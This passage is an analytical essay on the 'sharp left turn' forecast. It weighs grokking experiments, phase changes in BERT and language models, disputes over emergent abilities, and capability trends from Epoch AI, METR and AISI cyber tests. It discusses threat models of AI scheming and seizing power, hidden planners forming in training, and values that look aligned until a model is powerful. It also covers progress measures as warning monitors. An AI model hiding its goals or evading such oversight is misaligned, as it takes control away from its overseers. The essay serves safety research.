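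Other readers attacked Garriga-Alonso's inference that AI won't scheme in future because it hasn't schemed so far. One commenter said that the same inference would rule out any new behavior. Models of the time hardly ever asked people for help when it would have been useful, but nobody concludes that smarter ones never will. A second commenter compared seizing power to a strong endgame position in chess, which a program doesn't steer toward until it is good enough to recognize it. Garriga-Alonso answered that a chess program that could talk would mention winning all the time, so people would know what it was after. That is a fair answer for an AI with a fixed goal that it talks about openly, but it works less well for one whose goals change as it learns.

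The most damaging objection was that an AI might want people to do well but have a slightly wrong idea of what that means. Its conversation and written reasoning would look fine, because the error would show up only when the AI became powerful enough to reshape the world around its idea. Garriga-Alonso agreed that giving a superintelligence the current models' understanding of human values would kill everyone. But he expects that understanding to improve along with intelligence, since an AI that cares about morality will want a better version of it. The commenter asked why an AI with slightly different values would want anyone to replace them. Garriga-Alonso then added to his post that models also tend to accept correction, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

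Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods, also disagreed and pointed readers to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post he had adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. He too considers most current language models pretty well aligned, so he and Garriga-Alonso differ mainly over how strong that evidence is. In *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a 2026 article in Transformer, Hubinger says that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than humans, which nobody had yet had to do. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says in the same article that researchers were still working "on easy mode". A commenter on Hubinger's post sides with the optimists and says current AI has already shown that intelligence doesn't have to look like the ruthless pursuit of a goal. That seems right, and it should count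 somewhat against people who thought any capable AI would look that way. It counts much less against Soares, who expected good behavior before the turn.

Garriga-Alonso's optimism about alignment also relies on gradual progress. In a written remark that Transformer quotes, he says that alignment is easier than people expect because developers can fail at it many times and learn from each failure. He thinks they will have these chances because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His reasons are that training a new model costs too much, models improve slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. If progress can jump suddenly, he loses much of his reason for optimism.

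### How the two doubts come apart

Not everyone links gradual progress to successful alignment. Pope accepts that progress could become very fast, but he expects most alignment techniques to survive it. Byrnes expects a fairly gradual transition but still thinks alignment will fail without a conceptual breakthrough. Both positions are consistent because how fast an AI gains abilities doesn't determine what it will use them for.

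The doubt about jumps applies mostly to claims 1a and 1b on the DeepMind researchers' list, that abilities generalize in many domains at once and in a discrete jump. The forecast requires neither. The same doubt also weakens claim 3, that people can't intervene, and Pope partly denies claim 1 when he says that an AI will need data from each new field. The doubt about lag applies to claim 2, that existing alignment techniques will fail. Proponents could keep most of the forecast even if they lost the whole argument about jumps, but they would have to give it up if they lost the argument about lag.

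To test the skeptics' doubt that ability will jump, researchers have to track how it grows. A grokking run can show that small, steady adjustments to a network's weights sometimes produce a late gain on one task, and occasionally a quick one. Pope's explanation of the human leap is compatible with that. In his account, learning goes to waste until something starts to preserve it, but a single network trained on a single table has no earlier generations whose learning it could recover. To model his account, an experimenter would need a series of short-lived networks that at some point begin to pass on what they have learned.

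Testing whether alignment would lag behind ability requires a system that has both an ability and a restriction. Pope suggests a way to do this with real models. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in ability, and proposes picking one of the 88 pairs and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. He expects some interference that ordinary engineering can fix, except for techniques that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. He is more worried about AI systems that refine their own training data, because a model gets its values largely from its data and a feedback loop could move those values away from human ones. Critics reply that the advances on his list are small and that they are mainly concerned about large ones. The proposed grokking experiment is roughly a small-network version of his test, so the same criticism applies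 to it even more strongly.

Testing Millidge's view that judging is easier than doing requires a different measurement. An experimenter could check whether a network learns to recognize correct answers to new problems before it learns to produce them. If so, the result would support his view, but it would not answer the proponents' main objection, because a network can recognize a forbidden answer and still give it.

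## Whether grokking resembles the way large models learn

All of these tests depend on the assumption that a small network learns in roughly the way a large one does. Several researchers think grokking is a quirk of small networks and artificial tasks. If they are right, either side can dismiss the results. The dispute has become more concrete since 2022, because researchers now understand in detail how one kind of network groks, and some have looked for similar delays in the training of language models.

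### What happens inside a network that groks

The best-understood example dates from 2022, when Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum got a small transformer to grok arithmetic on a clock. Nanda worked out how a network trained to add on a clock with 113 hours gets its answers. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller analysis.

The researchers trained a single-layer network to add pairs of numbers on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, with strong weight decay. The network quickly got all the training pairs right but kept failing on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

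The network adds by rotating. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle, so that each number corresponds to an angle. To add 60 and 70, turn through the angle for 60 and then through the angle for 70. This goes past a full turn and ends at 17, the right answer on this clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as:

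cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c this score:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single value of k barely separates the correct answer from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. The correct answer scores highest for every value, but the wrong answers that come close differ from one value to another, so the correct answer has a clearly higher total.

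The evidence for this account is unusually good. Sums of these five waves explain 95 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. The network's performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted all the others.

"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" divides the training of a small network on modular addition into three phases. The network first memorizes the training pairs. It then builds a general method, which adds numbers by treating them as rotations, while the memorized answers are still in place. Finally, weight decay removes the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumps only in this last phase, because until then the memorization interferes with the network's answers to pairs it hasn't seen.

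According to Nanda, the network switches because memorizing takes more weight for every additional example, while the rotation method takes the same amount however many examples there are. With enough examples, the rotation method needs less weight, so weight decay pushes the network toward it. The network memorizes first because it can do so piece by piece, while the parts of the rotation method are of little use until they work together.

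Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden phase with two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that show an ability forming before test scores improve. The first is how well the rotation method does alone, when everything except the five frequencies is deleted. To get the second, they delete the five frequencies and check how much the network depends on them at that point in training. Both measures change smoothly, well before test accuracy moves. This counts against an early suggestion by Millidge that the network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training set until it finds a general one.

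In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík draws a different lesson from grokking, arguing that neural networks have genuinely emergent abilities and that predicting when a network will acquire one is practically impossible. He cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth can affect a network as much as choosing all the starting weights again. But that sensitivity doesn't rule out orderly progress. Nanda's networks settle on different frequencies depending on their random starting weights, yet they consistently grok.

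Progress measures matter for claim 3 of the forecast, that people can't intervene in time, because such measures could in principle provide a warning. Nanda's don't yet do that, because to compute them he needed to know which frequencies the network would end up using, and he learned this by studying the finished network. He showed that someone who already knew those frequencies could have seen the change all along.

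A measure designed for one mechanism may also fail on another. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes "fake grokking", in which test scores rise late although the internal circuit that usually accounts for the rise hasn't formed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) studies a model simple enough to analyze mathematically and finds that similar learning curves can have different causes. The model can give almost the right weight to the feature that matters and still do badly on tests because it has also learned irrelevant features. An experimenter therefore can't determine from the curve alone what a grokking network has learned, or when.

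### Why abilities with several parts arrive late

Like the rotation method, induction heads need several parts to work together, and they occur in real language models. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Curie" when "Marie" appears again. One part of the network has to record which word came before each word. Another has to use that record to find the word that followed the earlier "Marie". Neither part does this job without the other, so it isn't obvious why training would start to build either of them.

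A calculation with two weights shows how it can happen. Suppose that an ability, s, is the product of two weights, a and b, and that training tries to bring s up to 1. The loss is ½(1 − ab)². Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much the change reduces the loss:

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Each weight grows at a rate that depends on the other, so if both start near zero, both grow slowly. If they are equal, the ability follows this equation:

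ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

If both weights start at 0.01, s starts at 0.0001. It reaches 10 percent at t = 3.5, one half at 4.6 and 90 percent at 5.7, where t is in arbitrary units of training. The rise from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes 2.2 units. A smaller starting value delays the rise but doesn't change how long it takes. If s starts at one millionth, it doesn't reach one half until 6.9, but the rise still takes 2.2 units.

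If the ability is just one weight, w, with loss ½(1 − w)², it also takes 2.2 units to go from 10 to 90 percent, but it starts to improve right away. So in this example, needing two parts causes a long wait in which nothing seems to happen. That wait makes the rise look sudden, but the rise is no faster than with one weight.

Early on, s doubles about every 0.35 units of t. By t = 2 it is about 55 times its starting value but still below 1 percent, so a test would probably miss it. The logarithm of s, however, climbs in a nearly straight line from the beginning. It is therefore a simple progress measure, and someone who knew the equation could use it to predict the rise in s.

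The calculation involves no training examples and no memorizing, so an ability can arrive late without grokking. That doesn't mean every ability in a large network will arrive late. In simulations where gradient descent had to learn a 100-by-100 grid of numbers, the loss plateaued when the grid had only one or a few underlying patterns. The plateau disappeared when the grid was as complex as possible, because some of the random starting weights were already close to something useful. It came back when the experimenter switched to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Whether an ability arrives late in a large model may depend on details like the complexity of what it has to learn and the training method.

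### Whether smooth curves hide many small jumps

Nanda thinks grokking is a special case of a phase change, a short stretch of training in which one ability goes from poor to good. When he trained small networks on several artificial tasks with unlimited data, they went through phase changes, but their performance on training examples and new ones improved together. He could produce grokking by adding weight decay and cutting the data to slightly more than the amount at which training favors memorizing and generalizing about equally. For the addition of five-digit numbers, this took 700 examples, out of about ten billion possible pairs. On this account, the late rise in test scores is a phase change that memorization has hidden.

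Phase changes also happen in language models. Researchers at Anthropic found that induction heads form during a short period of training, when the model also gets much better at using earlier parts of a text. Nanda conjectures that phase changes are everywhere. He suggests that a large model learns a huge number of abilities, each perhaps in its own phase change, and that the total loss looks smooth because these changes are small and happen at different times. In one of his toy tasks, a network had to learn ten separate rules for copying a number, and it learned each one in its own phase change.

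Later work on language models supports part of the conjecture. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a case in BERT, an early language model from Google, where the overall loss declines smoothly while performance changes abruptly on particular kinds of phrase.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a way to find such changes without deciding in advance which ability to look for. They track the loss on each example, split its changes by the direction in which the weights moved, and group examples that improve at the same time along the same direction. In a network that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping the ordinary loss curves revealed only digit positions, while their method also found the skill of carrying a digit. They found interpretable groups in an English language model too.

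This is good evidence that an average hides many changes, but weaker evidence that those changes are abrupt. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when improvement accelerates most. Even a gentle curve has such a moment, so one has to check the shape of each curve to tell whether the change was sudden.

If Nanda is right, skeptics can't take reassurance from a smooth loss curve, because it is little evidence about whether a particular dangerous ability will appear smoothly. But the conjecture also helps skeptics, because it explains why large models improve so steadily overall, since many small jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve. Claim 1b, that abilities generalize in a discrete jump, would require either many phase changes at once or a single one that many other abilities depend on. Soares's attractor argument implies that something like the second could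 happen, but Nanda's work doesn't show that it will.

Results from BERT hint at the first possibility. In the ordinary model, the ability to predict a word from the words just before it seemed to improve for every length of context at the same time. In a version trained to suppress one of the model's grammatical habits, the improvements came one after another. But *Sudden Drops in the Loss* also notes that the ordinary model improved late in training, when there were fewer saved copies to examine, so separate changes may only have looked simultaneous. These are changes within a single training run, so different evidence is needed to tell whether successive frontier models jump ahead of one another.

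Developmental interpretability, a research program launched in 2023, centers on phase changes. Its supporters want to understand a trained network by reconstructing the order in which its parts formed. A commenter on the original proposal gave probably the clearest safety argument for the program, which is that people can predict where a network is heading while it changes slowly, but not during a phase change. Developers therefore most need to detect phase changes, so that they can inspect the new structure or stop the run.

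The program's results so far are mixed. When its researchers looked closely at how induction heads form, they found two stages. The loss hardly changed during the first, which is the kind of hidden transition they hoped to find. *Developmental stages in multi problem grokking* is less encouraging. A network learned addition and multiplication together while the experimenter tracked the local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex the network's current solution is. The experimenter hypothesized that each task would show up as a separate stage in the curve, but neither did. If the measure can't separate two tasks in a toy network, it may have difficulty separating the thousands that a language model learns.

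The program's supporters also say grokking is too specialized to be their main example, and they prefer induction heads. They don't expect every dangerous ability to appear through a phase change.

### Whether a planner could emerge this way

The 2022 proposal that a planner, or mesa-optimizer, could replace an AI's memorized moves relies on the same mechanism. The planner first takes over in a few situations simple enough for it to get right. This saves space if the planner and a list of the situations it handles together take up less space than the moves it replaces. As the planner improves, the list gets longer.

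The post's author expects the planner to be far more capable than its job requires. By analogy with the human leap, the planner might use a network's resources much better than the memorized moves did. That would leave it spare capacity to think about other things, perhaps including the fact that training selects it for matching those moves.

The reply that grokking provides no such mechanism for language models has held up fairly well. Grokking networks train on the same few thousand examples repeatedly, whereas a language model sees most of its training text about once, so it has less opportunity to memorize a complete set of answers that something simpler could replace.

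The post also mentions a route that avoids this objection, in which a planner forms early, as induction heads do, through a phase change alone, with no memorizing beforehand. But the planner would have to be useful while it was still crude, and the post's story, in which it takes over one situation at a time, sounds rather gradual. A planner would also be much more complicated than an induction head, and nobody has shown that training assembles something so large in one short stretch.

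### The case that grokking is an accident of poor training

Pope was once excited about grokking because he thought it might be a minimal example of how neural networks generalize. In 2023 he wrote that he had been far too excited, and that grokking was probably an unimportant side effect of how researchers train these networks. He also objected to the word, which suggests a flash of understanding, and proposed "eventual recovery from overfitting" instead.

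He argues, in part, that the logarithmic axis on the original graph makes the rise look more sudden than it was. He agrees that grokking can be quick when weight decay drives it. But the famous run had no weight decay, and he attributes its generalization to slingshots. These occur when the loss gets so small that the computer rounds it badly, and the optimizer amplifies the error into a sudden, disruptive change in the weights. If he is right, the network learned the rule partly because of rounding errors.

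Pope's main argument is that a well-trained network shouldn't grok. Other researchers had found ways to remove the delay by changing the training settings, in some cases just by starting with smaller weights. He concluded that grokking needs a moderately bad setup, one that lets the network memorize first but has a weak pressure that eventually corrects the mistake. Developers of a very capable AI would presumably train it well, so he sees little reason to expect lessons from grokking to transfer. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) recounts a later result that fits his view, in which researchers sped up grokking by more than 50 times just by amplifying the slowly varying part of the signal that adjusts the weights.

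Pope's own experiment gives his argument less support. He reported avoiding grokking entirely by removing weight decay, lowering the learning rate, using all the data at every step and calculating the loss more precisely. When a commenter asked whether this had removed the delay or the generalization, Pope answered that it had removed the generalization. His network memorized the training set and never generalized. This shows that grokking depends on some corrective pressure, but it doesn't show that better training produces immediate generalization.

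Nanda and Pope agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. Nanda also says that the delay appears only with limited data and the right amount of weight decay, so Pope's argument is a good reason not to expect the delay in a frontier model. It gives little reason to doubt phase changes, which Nanda still saw when data were unlimited. Pope accepts that phase changes happen in realistic models, and would rather study them in those models.

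Another of Pope's points may matter more for the sharp left turn. Grokking experiments usually compare memorizing, which doesn't generalize at all, with a single correct rule. A large model could learn any of many rules that all fit its training data but differ on new cases. The failure in claim 2 is of this kind, because a restriction can hold throughout training and turn out to mean something else later. An experiment that only compares memorizing with generalizing can't detect that failure. Adding a restriction to the arithmetic would help somewhat, because a network could extend "never answer 7" to new problems in more than one way.

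In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue more broadly against treating grokking as a practical problem. They call it an edge case that doesn't concern people who train frontier models, noting that it mostly occurs on small algorithmic datasets and usually weakens as the dataset grows. Researchers have had to start with greatly inflated weights to get it on other kinds of data. When they wrote, attempts to find the standard form in realistic settings had failed.

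They still think grokking is worth studying as an extreme case that can expose mistakes in general theories of learning. They cite Nanda's progress measures as one example, and conclude more generally that researchers who see a surprising jump should look for a better measure of the steady improvement underneath. This is a modest use for grokking, but it doesn't require frontier models to grok.

Grokking is fragile even in the task that made it famous. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a network to add on the original 97-hour clock and changed only how they divided the addition table into training and test sets. A random split can put 3 + 5 in the training set and 5 + 3 in the test set, but they always kept such mirrored pairs together. The training set still contained half the table, but grokking disappeared. Test accuracy stayed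 low throughout all ten runs, so the network didn't generalize early either. When they relaxed the rule so that about 70 percent of the pairs stayed together, grokking gradually came back.

A likely reason is that the new split teaches the network fewer distinct facts. The table has 4,753 different sums if 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as one. A random half of the table covers about three quarters of them, but a mirrored half covers only about half. That can't be the whole explanation, because Nanda's network generalized from a random 30 percent of its table, which also covers only about half of the distinct sums on his clock. His larger clock and strong weight decay may account for the difference.

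Tian and colleagues explain grokking in terms of two sets of weights, those that do well on the training examples and those that do well on the test examples. If the sets overlap only partly, a network can land in the part that fits only the training examples and take a long time to leave. More data brings the sets closer together. The researchers tried a range of training settings on a harder task. As they added data, none of the settings led to pure memorizing anymore, and in some, training and test accuracy rose together. They conclude that grokking is a sign of too little data for the size of the network. Frontier models train on enormous amounts of text, which is another reason to doubt that they grok as a whole.

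The mirrored split also caused a false alarm. The network's weights became slightly more concentrated on a few frequencies, which would normally suggest that the rotation method was forming, but the network never learned to add. Anyone using progress measures as a warning system will need to know how often they suggest an ability that never develops.

### Delays in language-model training

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion weights. They examined ten copies of the model saved at different points in training, which went through the data only about once. They counted a piece of training text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. They tested each copy on mathematics, programming, common-sense questions and a specialized science subject.

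They found no general grokking, in which a model memorizes most of its data and later generalizes everywhere at once, but they did find local delays. They sorted the training texts by when the model memorized them and the test questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, then paired groups on similar subjects. In the pairs they show, which are from mathematics, the model's answers to the test questions improved well after its loss on the matching texts had leveled off. The delays tended to be longer for texts that the model memorized later.

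Li and colleagues also found two possible progress measures. OLMoE sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks, and these form the text's route. After the loss leveled off, similar texts came to follow more similar routes, and each route became more consistent from layer to layer. Both changes tracked test accuracy closely, with correlations between about 0.92 and 0.99 in absolute value, while training loss tracked it poorly. Unlike Nanda's measures, these can be used without first understanding the algorithm the model ends up learning.

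The result is suggestive, but the method makes it look more like grokking than it may be. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the step at which the model began to get them right. Each group's average score would therefore rise sharply at that step even if the model's ability in the subject grew smoothly. The correlations come from fewer than ten points in a single training run. "Memorized" also has an unusual meaning here, because a model can have a low loss on text it hasn't reached yet if it has learned enough from similar text. A grokking network, in contrast, memorizes examples it has seen thousands of times.

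Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two other objections in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. Li and colleagues gave each copy of the model some extra training before testing it, so the original training may not have caused all of the delay. Li and colleagues also identified grokking from the training loss, without using held-out examples of the same task.

Muckatira and colleagues tried to get closer to the original design. They trained much smaller language models, with 35 to 130 million weights, on ordinary web text for 2,000 steps. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences like "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model got a pair right if it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time. If the key phrase, such as "Paula references", appeared word for word in the training text,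 the pair counted as exposed. The other pairs served as the test set.

In five kinds of grammar problem, the models reached 80 percent accuracy on exposed pairs before unexposed ones. With the 60-million-weight model, unexposed pairs took another 100 to 900 steps, depending on the problem and the run. A sixth kind showed no delay. When the researchers divided the pairs at random 1,000 times, delays as long as the real ones were rare. The models' preference for the correct sentence mostly grew over the same period, so the delay isn't just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

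This study probably gives the clearest evidence of a grokking-like delay in ordinary language-model training, but the delay was mild. It lasted at most 900 steps, compared with roughly 100,000 in the original division experiment, and the models hadn't finished memorizing anything. The researchers also started with 67 kinds of problem and kept only those in which they could measure a delay. Random splits don't rule out word frequency as another possible cause. Phrases that occur word for word on the web tend to contain common words, and a model learns about common words sooner.

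The same study supports Nanda's conjecture better than it supports the comparison with grokking. The overall loss fell smoothly while different kinds of grammar improved at different times, so the loss didn't show when the models learned any one of them.

Large language models could in future be trained more like grokking networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that grokking matters for language models because developers are running out of high-quality human text. If they respond by training for much longer on the text they have, their models will see the same examples many times, as grokking networks do. But Nanda doubted that any one amount of repetition would make a whole language model grok. The amount of data at which a general solution becomes more efficient than memorizing probably varies a lot from one ability to another. Some abilities would generalize at once, some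 never would, and the rest would grok at different times.

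## Whether frontier models gain abilities suddenly

Even if parts of a frontier model grok, its users may never notice a sudden change. "Sudden" can describe a change within one training run, a difference between a small model and a larger one, or a jump from one release to the next. Grokking is direct evidence only about changes within a run. The network that learned modular division had the same roughly 400,000 weights throughout training, and there was no later version to compare it with.

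If every large language model learned some skill abruptly a tenth of the way through training, nobody outside the company would see it happen, because companies release finished models, which would all have the skill. A new release can also be far better than the last one because the company spent ten times as much on training it, even if every skill improved gradually. Byrnes expects the dangerous transition to take longer than one training run, so evidence about releases is more relevant to his version of the forecast than evidence about single runs.

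### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about suddenness concerns models of different sizes and began in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of short calculations such as three-digit addition, while a version with 13 billion weights did clearly better. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities just by extending the smaller models' results. They also mentioned that giving credit only for completely correct answers might make gradual improvement look abrupt.

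A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made that catch their main argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring. When they rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough score.

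A task with 30 steps shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a model has the same chance, p, of getting each step right, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of success is p³⁰:

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

Going from 80 to 90 percent accuracy per step adds only about 4 percentage points to the success rate, while going from 95 to 99 percent adds more than 50. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the model had gained the ability rather suddenly, though they could have predicted the rise from the accuracy per step. The rise comes later on a longer task. At 100 steps, 95 percent accuracy gives a success rate of 0.6 percent, and 99 percent gives 37 percent. The formula underestimates the success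 rate of a model that corrects its own mistakes, as current models often do.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* recounts a real case from chess. Among language models, only large ones could find a move that gives checkmate, but smaller ones had been getting steadily better at suggesting legal moves, which finding a checkmate requires. A test of checkmates alone would have missed that progress.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain a lot of the 2022 evidence, but they don't show that abrupt gains never matter. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so anyone who relies on the answer cares about the all-or-nothing score. Later work also found gains that stay abrupt even under scores that give partial credit.

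*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), by Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues, compared models whose training differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights. On some tasks, models of the same size split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that mostly hadn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss.

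If 10 percent of runs learn a skill at one model size, 50 percent at the next and 90 percent at the one after, the average over many runs climbs steadily. But a company that trains one model of each size will probably see failure followed by success. If frontier models behave like this, even a good forecast can only give the probability that the next model will have the skill. Companies won't train a frontier model twenty times to measure that probability, so they would have to estimate it from smaller models.

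Havlík says that the dispute over metrics misses what emergence is. He uses the word for an ability that belongs to a network as a whole and that nobody could derive from its individual neurons, such as recognizing cats. That may well describe networks accurately, but such an ability can still arrive slowly, so emergence in his sense is not evidence for claim 1b, that abilities generalize in a discrete jump.

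### How BERT learned grammar

The evidence for abrupt changes within a training run is better, and some of it comes from real language models. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* reports a change big enough to show up in a model's total loss. The researchers trained BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, from three different random starting points. Each time, the loss fell steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000, a period covering about 3 percent of the first 300,000 steps, which they analyzed.

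BERT has components called attention heads, which draw on other words in a sentence while the model processes one of them. During the drop, some heads quickly specialized in grammatical relations. In the phrase "ugly nests", for instance, such a head connects the adjective to its noun. The researchers measured this specialization by comparing the heads' connections with standard grammatical diagrams of the same sentences. Later in the drop, the model began to improve rapidly on a test in which it has to prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair.

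To test whether the grammar depended on the specialized heads, the researchers penalized those connections during training. A model trained under the penalty throughout never learned the more complicated grammar. So the early internal change was necessary for the later outward one, not just a side effect of learning.

Harsh scoring doesn't explain this case. The breaks remained when the researchers used continuous scores and when they plotted progress against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps. The case doesn't look like grokking either, because the model didn't have to memorize its training text and then train further before the breaks appeared.

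Anyone monitoring the attention heads would have seen signs of the grammatical ability before it appeared, which is encouraging for people who want progress measures. But the researchers knew which structure to look for because linguists have long studied grammar. Nobody has a comparable description of what planning or deception should look like inside a network.

The timing of the intervention also mattered. Applying the penalty for the first 3,000 steps and then removing it produced a model that was still better than an ordinary one long afterward. Removing it during another abrupt change, at around step 6,000, gave the worst results of all, and models that trained under the penalty for longer than that had lasting trouble forming the specialized heads. People could intervene here, unlike in the sharp left turn as claim 3 describes it, but a badly timed attempt did lasting damage.

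The experiment shows that abrupt learning happens in ordinary language-model training. But BERT is tiny by current standards and grammar is one fairly narrow skill, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about whether a frontier model could become good at many unrelated things in the same short stretch of training.

### Measured progress from one release to the next

The broadest measures of AI capability have risen fairly smoothly from one release to the next. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year.

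The change of pace may have included a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started above the older trend, then improved two to three times as fast. This is probably the closest thing in the recent record to a discontinuity, meaning a gain far larger than the earlier trend would predict.

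Still, the evidence for a jump isn't very strong. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted the individual measures well. In another analysis, Epoch AI described the index as bending in April 2024, when its growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. A bend and a jump can look alike in data from a few dozen releases when each score is uncertain by several points.

The speedup may also be narrower than it looks. The three measures that show it consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI warns that this measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a change.

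More recently, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A line that starts at the score of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and rises by 14 points a year would reach about 167 by November 2026. By this rough calculation, Fable 5.2 was half a year ahead of the trend. That is a noticeable acceleration, but much smaller than the break between chimpanzees and humans that Soares has in mind.

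METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate of doubling, a smooth trend can take models from three-hour tasks to thirty-hour ones in about a year.

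How smooth the trend looks depends partly on the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those which take 30. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain.

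The doubling time seems more reliable than any single model's score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were consistently too high or too low. The results are therefore weaker evidence about whether one release jumped ahead of its predecessor than about the general pace of progress.

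AI systems that do AI research are one of the two routes to very fast progress that Pope considered possible. The clearest public evidence about this route comes from METR's study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup.

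Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter argues that the points on METR's public graph also fit a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. If that is right, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time gain from a larger model. Progress sped up under either reading, but the two lead to different forecasts, because the gain from a larger model doesn't keep compounding unless companies keep increasing the size.

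### When a smooth trend crosses a threshold

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had a new ability if only finished attacks count, but it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The arithmetic is the same as in the 30-step task, although the steps of a real test like this one are unlikely to be equally hard.

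AISI later built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models, from the next generation, succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

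AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore shows what the models can do in favorable conditions. A real company with people defending its network would be a harder target.

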